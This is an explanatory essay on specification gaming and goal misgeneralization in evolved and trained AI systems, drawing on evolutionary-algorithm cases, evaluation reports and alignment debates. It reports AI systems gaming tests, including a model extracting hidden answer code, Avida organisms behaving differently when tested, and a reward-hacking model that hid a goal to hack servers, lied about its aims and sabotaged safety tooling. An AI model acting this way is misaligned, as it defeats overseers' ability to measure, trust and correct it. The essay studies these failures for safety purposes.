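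In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's AI class at the University of Texas competed at five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. One entry was a neural network produced by an evolutionary search. The search was meant to find a network that played well, and it measured success by games won. The networks could choose squares at enormous distances, and those that opened with a very distant move won often. Their opponents' programs enlarged their boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the game. At one byte per square, a board a million squares wide and a million high would fill a terabyte.

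The third story comes from Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, who wanted to study how digital organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. To isolate this effect, he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. It removed any mutant that was faster than its parent.

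Copying speeds stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. He changed the test to use random inputs, like those in the main environment. The organisms then evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the main environment and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors had.

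The test removed organisms that were fast while being measured and left those that were fast only at other times, so none of them needed to intend to deceive.

### Goodhart's law

Lehman and colleagues compare such cases to Goodhart's law, usually stated as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A school's exam results may be good because its pupils understand mathematics, for example, but if its funding depends on those results, teachers may drill pupils on past papers instead of helping them understand the subject.

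A stronger search can make this problem worse. Suppose that the true quality of candidates is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that an honest candidate's score equals its quality. One candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the test, so it scores 150 although its quality is 0. The search tries random candidates and keeps the one with the highest score:

| Candidates tried | Chance that the winner exploits the flaw | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
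|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 103.9 | 89.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 131.6 | 36.7 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 150.0 | 0.005 |

The average score keeps rising while the quality collapses. A small search is also a poor test of a fitness function, because the first row shows a 99% chance that the flaw won't appear. An evolutionary algorithm may reach the result in the last row sooner than random sampling would, since candidates that exploit the flaw even slightly leave more offspring.

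The example assumes that exploiting the flaw scores higher than any genuine solution. If a genuine solution could score 200, a strong enough search might eventually find it. But Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task.

### Eleven hours or seven weeks

Systems trained by gradient descent also game their tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

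The result depended mostly on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR's usual method gives a figure of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6. The highest of its three figures is nearly seven full-time working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, and the interval for the middle one extends to more than five working years. METR did not consider any of the three robust. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the wording of the tasks may also have affected how often the model cheated.

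The noughts-and-crosses networks won with a trick that selection had built into them. GPT-5.6 Sol could look for a new trick while it worked on a task, so it might game even a test that nobody had used in training.

How often a model games its score also depends on the kind of task. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models ordinary instructions that did not mention cheating. The models gamed 30.5% of their attempts at open-ended research tasks, but only 2.9% at narrower programming tasks. This is a problem for scoring general intelligence, because handling open-ended tasks is a large part of it.

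### Changing the test

People usually respond to gaming by changing the test, and this often works. GenProg produced properly repaired programs after researchers corrected the fitness functions or banned certain behaviour. But each correction fixes only a flaw that somebody has noticed.

Peter Krcah, who evolved virtual creatures to jump, first scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then scored how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some of the new creatures scored almost ten times as high, but they were long poles with large blocks on top. They toppled over, which swung the foot of the pole into the air. Their scores looked like a great improvement, and Krcah learned what had happened by watching them.

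William Punch and a group of physicists had less success when they searched for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a formula for the energy, but the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the formula, but the next result broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

Another remedy is to put the scoring program out of the candidates' reach. In one GenProg experiment, programs scored well if their output matched the answers in certain text files. One program deleted the files, and then it and the other candidates received perfect scores. Adamczewski and Bloom prevent tampering by checking proofs in a sealed-off environment that receives only the text of the submission. A similar separation might have protected the check that an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine defeated. It would not have caught the empty-list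 program, which did not tamper with anything.

### Human judges

People can reject an absurd result even if nobody has written a rule against it. Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to infer the arrangement of underground rock from the echoes of explosions. The results scored very well on a standard geological measure, but an expert found them unbelievable. The expert's knowledge was partly tacit, like the ability to recognise a cup, so the fitness function had left it out.

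But human judgement is slow. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, used thirty referees to judge 39 submissions, with two or three assigned to each. Reviewing candidates this way is impractical for a search that produces thousands of them.

Judges can also be wrong when they see only part of what happened. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot that learned from people's choices between short videos of what it did. The researchers wanted it to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping. Judges who had seen the robot from other angles would probably not have rewarded this behaviour.

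### Several objectives at once

A candidate that games one measure may do badly on another, so researchers often combine several. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used language models to evolve programs for managing computer systems. In one project, some candidates got high scores by skipping a stage of the evaluation. Cheng and colleagues recommend measuring correctness, efficiency and robustness together, and adding tests designed to expose cheating.

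But someone has to decide how much each measure counts. One of their programs rearranged the rows and columns of a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier work. The fitness function gave equal weight to the share of work reused and to the program's own speed:

score = 0.5 × (share reused) + 0.5 × 1 / (1 + running time)

Suppose time is measured in seconds and the original table already allows 10% reuse. A program that changes nothing takes almost no time and scores 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55. One that raises reuse to 70% but takes four seconds scores 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.45, so the useless program wins. This did not happen in the actual run, where the evolved program kept about the same level of reuse as the published method and ran three times as fast. But the formula did not guarantee that result, and Cheng and colleagues report that they struggled to choose weights for another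 problem.

Some evolutionary algorithms avoid weighting the objectives by discarding a candidate only if another beats it on every one. This works less well as objectives are added. With ten unrelated objectives, a random candidate beats another on all ten in only one of 1,024 comparisons, on average. In a population of 100, more than nine-tenths of the candidates would survive, so selection would have little effect.

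*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that gaming will remain possible under any finite set of tests. It recommends extending tests to cover the areas of highest risk, rather than trying to eliminate gaming. It also advises adding tests whenever an AI system gets new tools, because each tool can affect things that the old tests don't measure.

### Learned judges

A learned judge is a model that people train to predict their own judgements, so that it can score thousands of candidates quickly. Cheng and colleagues suggest showing researchers pairs of solutions, such as a faster one and a fairer one, and inferring from their choices how much each quality should count. They had not yet tested this. It would spare people from choosing those weights themselves, but the judge could still be wrong about solutions unlike those it learned from, which a strong search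 is likely to produce.

Language models can also act as judges without special training. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a panel of them missed 6.5% of confirmed cases of gaming. That may be good enough for a single inspection, but an evolutionary search would need many. If it produced 1,000 gamed candidates, a panel with the same miss rate would miss about 65, and selection would then favour the descendants of those 65.

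It is safer to keep a judge out of the search and use it only on the final candidate, so that selection can't adapt to the judge's mistakes. Google did something similar when it tested AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule on more recent workloads before using it. But this protection weakens if people keep rerunning the search until a candidate passes. If 20 searches each ended with a gamed candidate, and the judge had an independent 6.5% chance of missing each one, there would be a 74% chance that at least one passed.

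## Would an evolved mind pursue what it was selected for, and could we tell?

Selection compares candidates only by what they do in the tests. Even if a fitness function had no flaws and each score exactly matched the quality of that behavior, two candidates that behaved identically in the tests would get the same score, however differently they would behave elsewhere.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training happens to be red, so the agent might learn to go to doors or go to red things.

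| Maze | Score of an agent that goes to doors | Score of an agent that goes to red things |
|---|---|---|
| Red door | 1 | 1 |
| Blue door, and a red object that isn't a door | 1 | 0 |

Training only on the first kind of maze will not favour either agent, however long it continues. Adding even a few mazes of the second kind favours door-seekers, but the engineer has to think of blue doors to add them. If these mazes make up 2% of the total, door-seekers score 1 on average and red-seekers 0.98. If offspring are proportional to score, door-seekers that start as one candidate in a thousand will equal the red-seekers in number after about 340 generations.

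### Contraception and sperm banks

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between what a process optimised a system to do and what the system itself tries to achieve, if it tries to achieve anything. A bottle cap keeps water in because a person searched for a design that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it.

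According to Hubinger and colleagues, most organisms, such as plants, follow rules that natural selection has favoured. Human brains also make plans, and their objectives differ from evolution's. Natural selection favours genes that spread, but people rarely care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues call this an "evocative analogy" and don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

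Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the analogy a larger role in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants.
2. The desires that spread, such as those for sex and sweet food, usually led to more descendants in the conditions of the time.
3. People later invented contraception and junk food, which satisfy these desires without the old result.
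4. Training an AI system also favours whatever motives lead to good scores during training, and a more capable system may find new ways to satisfy them.

Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what people pursued and what helped them survive became a big one when technology improved. Many people do want children, but *A lot of people want kids*, on the book's website, points out that hardly anyone tries to have as many offspring as possible and that sperm banks have to pay their donors.

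*Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates two claims that people often conflate. The first, that humans regularly give up genetic fitness for other things, is clearly true. The second is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only in the way that humans value fitness. Contraception is strong evidence for the first claim but much weaker evidence for the second.

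Another post, *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals. It accepts that treating fitness as the equivalent of the training score can avoid this problem.

### Did evolution train people or their teachers?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope raises a more serious objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Genes set up a brain and the rewards it learns from. The brain then learns for a lifetime before selection makes its next small change to the genes. At two updates a second, which Pope considers conservative, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. Gradient descent changes an AI system's weights directly rather than through a separate learner.

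Pope also denies that modern humans are an example of a trained system misbehaving in a new environment. Modern people learn from birth in modern surroundings, rather than growing up as hunter-gatherers and then moving to a city, so Pope counts them and their distant ancestors as separate training runs.

This is a good reason not to treat human evolution as a forecast for language models. Another is that a language model learns from human writing what people mean by honesty and harm, so its training can at least make use of these ideas. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favour those who valued it.

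Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that people are unlikely to build general intelligence the way evolution did. In the analogy he rejects, an automated search does most of the design work and finds an algorithm that can then think on its own. Byrnes expects people to design the learning algorithm themselves, as engineers designed aircraft.

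One of his reasons is the time each trial would take. If every candidate had to learn about the world from nothing, a single trial might last weeks or months. At one month per generation, 1,000 generations would take 83 years. Programmers would lose patience and start improving the algorithm by hand.

Neither reply is much comfort if a genetic algorithm really does grow the mind. How far the comparison with human evolution applies then depends on what the algorithm changes:

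| What the search changes | What each candidate learns for itself | How close this is to human evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, by gradient descent | Little that lasts | Not very close |
| Weights, by mutation and selection | Little that lasts | Closer, because selection uses only scores |
| The learning rule and its rewards | Nearly everything | Very close |

NEAT, which evolves the wiring and weights of small networks, belongs in the second row. Clune's plan to evolve learning rules and Turing's search over child machines belong in the third. Pope says that to repeat evolution's failure, a developer would have to create an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer search, and leave it unsupervised. He considers this an insane way to build AI, but someone who copied natural evolution closely would do all of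 it.

Engineers wouldn't have to copy evolution that closely. They could watch candidates as they learned, test them in many environments and remove any that began to pursue the wrong thing. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether a safe system would be easier to build by designing the learning algorithm by hand or by finding it through search. He expects difficult problems with the system's goals either way.

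### The coin at the end of the level

Direct training can also produce the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

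The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues an unintended goal. An agent that lost its abilities instead, and fell into the first pit, would usually be less dangerous.

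They found similar behaviour in other games:

- **Cheese in a maze.** The cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent still went to the corner.
- **Lines and gems.** The agent learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time.
- **Keys and chests.** The agent earned points only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they became plentiful, the agent often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

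The last result is most like the human example, because the agent kept pursuing something that had once helped it get reward.

More varied training helped. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The maze needed more variation, and the agent kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area in training.

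These networks were small, and the researchers had deliberately made the training ambiguous and knew what to vary. For a mind trained on thousands of tasks, nobody would have a complete list of the things that happened to occur together throughout training.

### When cheating spreads

A language model trained on a flawed score can learn more than how to exploit it. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, the usual name for specification gaming when a system learns from rewards. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a language model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. As they expected, it learned to cheat.

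The model also began to misbehave in ways the researchers had not trained or told it to. It considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to follow safety rules. When the researchers asked about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning that its goal was to hack Anthropic's servers and that it should hide this to avoid being shut down. It then gave a false answer about wanting to help people.

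The researchers also asked the model to help write code for the safety study itself. Anthropic reports that it tried to sabotage this work 12% of the time, for example by writing a weaker tool for detecting misconduct. After further training on human judgements, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks, so someone who tested it only by chatting would have missed the problem.

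Changing the instructions worked much better. During training, the researchers told the model that exploiting the scoring was allowed. It still cheated on nearly all the tasks, but Anthropic reported that its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. Strict warnings against cheating made that misconduct worse. Anthropic's explanation is that a model that cheats despite a warning learns to associate cheating with deception and sabotage, while a model that has permission to cheat doesn't.

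The rewards for cheating were the same in both cases, so the score alone did not determine what the model learned. But the hints made cheating more likely, and Anthropic was studying its own models. The explanation also depends on associations the model had probably picked up from human writing. An evolved mind that had never read human writing might not connect cheating with sabotage, although it could make connections that nobody would expect.

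### An evolved circuit that used disconnected parts

If tests can't show what a system will do elsewhere, it can also be difficult to find out by looking inside it. An experiment from the 1990s shows this difficulty even in a system of only 100 parts.

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit on a real chip. The chip had a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and software could change what each cell did and which neighbours it took signals from. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner, which took 1,800 bits to describe. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

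This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson didn't supply one. Each cell reacted in less than 5 billionths of a second, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Each generation had 50 candidates. The computer loaded each one onto the chip and played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. Apart from small corrections to the two averages, the score was proportional to

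size of (average output for the low tone − average output for the high tone)

Earlier experiments had failed because they counted only whether the output was above or below a threshold. The new score rewarded very small improvements. Testing 50 candidates for five seconds each over 5,000 generations takes about 14.5 days, and the whole experiment lasted two to three weeks.

| Generation | What the best circuit did |
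|---|---|
| 0 | Gave a constant 5 volts, whatever the tone |
| 220 | Mostly copied the input to the output |
| 1,100 | Held almost steady at 5 volts for the low tone only |
| 1,400 | Gave mostly high output for the low tone and mostly low for the high tone, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Worked with the voltages the other way round, apart from rapid flickering |
| 4,100 | Worked without visible errors |

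To find out how the final circuit worked, Thompson removed every cell with no path to the output, which left about half of them. He then tried fixing the outputs of cells at constant values, keeping each change if the circuit still worked, and found that only 32 cells mattered.

Some of these 32 cells had no connected path through which they could affect the output. Holding one of them constant severely damaged the circuit's performance, although its own output went nowhere. Thompson suggested that such cells might influence their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which. Even a complete wiring diagram therefore left out something the circuit needed.

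The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked over the range of about 10°C that the population had experienced. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker. When he moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%, although another circuit in the population worked almost perfectly there. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

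Human designers avoid such surprises by dividing a circuit into parts and limiting how the parts affect each other, but Thompson's genetic algorithm had no limits of this kind. Clune expected a mind grown by his own method to be hard to understand too.

### Reading a language model

Language models are easier to inspect than Thompson's circuit in one respect. They run on digital hardware, which engineers design to keep stray electrical effects from changing the results. Researchers can record every number in the network, change any of them and run it again, but they have difficulty finding out what the numbers mean.

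A common method is to look for a pattern of activity that appears whenever a model deals with a concept, then strengthen or weaken it and see what the model does. In April 2026, Anthropic researchers reported finding patterns in one of its Claude models that correspond to emotions such as desperation. Strengthening the desperation pattern made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it couldn't solve honestly. In some cases its written reasoning stayed calm, so a person reading only the text would have had no warning. The experiment shows that the pattern affects what the model does, but not that the model feels desperate.

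This is good evidence of a cause, much like Thompson's test of holding one cell constant at a time. It doesn't show that researchers have found every cause, or that the pattern has the same effect in situations they haven't tried.

A stronger test is to plant a goal in a model and ask people to find it. Anthropic did this in 2025 with a model it had trained to exploit known flaws in a system for scoring answers, and to keep this secret. Three of four teams found the hidden goal. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it. But the training data helped the successful teams a lot, and they knew there was something to find.

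An evolved mind may not always have a single goal to find. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent, the part that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin. A mind could also work mostly by habits that suit different situations, without representing any overall objective. Hubinger and colleagues would not call such a system an optimiser, but it could still do harm.

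Inspection can therefore reveal some bad goals and suggest which tests to run next, but it cannot yet show that a large model has none. It is also safer not to use inspection, or any other fallible test, to select candidates in an evolutionary search.

### What OpenAI learned by testing

Developers still rely heavily on tests of behaviour. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that several language models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes withheld or distorted information that mattered to the task. OpenAI had built o3 and could read all its weights, but researchers had to run the model to find this out.

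The public was already using o3 by then, and the tests didn't necessarily explain its behaviour. A model might hide information because it has a different goal, because it misunderstands what the user needs, or because it has learned to put appearing to finish a task above everything else.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. Suppose that a model misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks. The chance that it gets through 3,000 independent tests without misbehaving is

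(1 − 1/1,000)³'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

Seeing no failures in 3,000 tests is therefore reasonable evidence that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000, provided that the tests resemble the tasks people will give the system. The CoinRun agent could have passed a million tests with the coin at the end of the level, and nobody would have learned that it was ignoring the coin.

### Breeders and wild populations

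An evolved system's goals also depend on who or what determines which variants survive. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, PNAS, 2026) considers AI systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. AlphaEvolve is close to a breeder scenario. Tierra, where programs competed to copy themselves and parasites soon appeared, is a small example of an ecosystem scenario.

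Selfish programs can spread through an ecosystem even if nobody wants them. If one program in a million copies itself 1% faster than the rest, it and its descendants will make up half the population after about 1,390 generations, or 58 days if a generation takes an hour. The faster program might be more useful to people, or it might just be better at avoiding deletion.

AI systems could evolve faster than animals do, partly because they can pass on what they have learned. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares AI systems to bacteria, which can become resistant to antibiotics by taking genes from quite different bacteria. A language model might similarly work out which abilities it needs to survive, then find the code for them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in a statement about the paper, says that people must keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI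 systems. That would be hard with models that anyone can download and copy.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition between AI developers is already a form of natural selection and will give AI systems drives for survival and power. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, replying to him in *The Selfish Machine*, are less worried about evolution under human direction. They argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that when people plan the changes and choose the survivors, selfishness doesn't necessarily help a system to spread.

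In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs*, Boudry thinks that even in a highly competitive market, people could select AI systems for helpfulness much as they bred dogs to be friendly and obedient. But he still sees a danger in undirected selection. In his Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and says it works as well in computers as in living things.

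The two sides agree that a lot depends on keeping control of reproduction, and differ mainly over how likely people are to lose that control. Dogs are encouraging evidence that directed selection can produce tame animals. But an owner can usually see when a dog is becoming dangerous, and a capable AI system, unlike a dog, might understand the tests used to select it.

A program can evolve to get around a test without understanding it. Charles Ofria found that organisms in Avida had evolved to copy themselves slowly only while he was testing them. He could correct this because copying speed is easy to measure in the main environment. Someone selecting programs for honesty would also need to know how they behaved outside the tests, where honesty may be much harder to check than copying speed.
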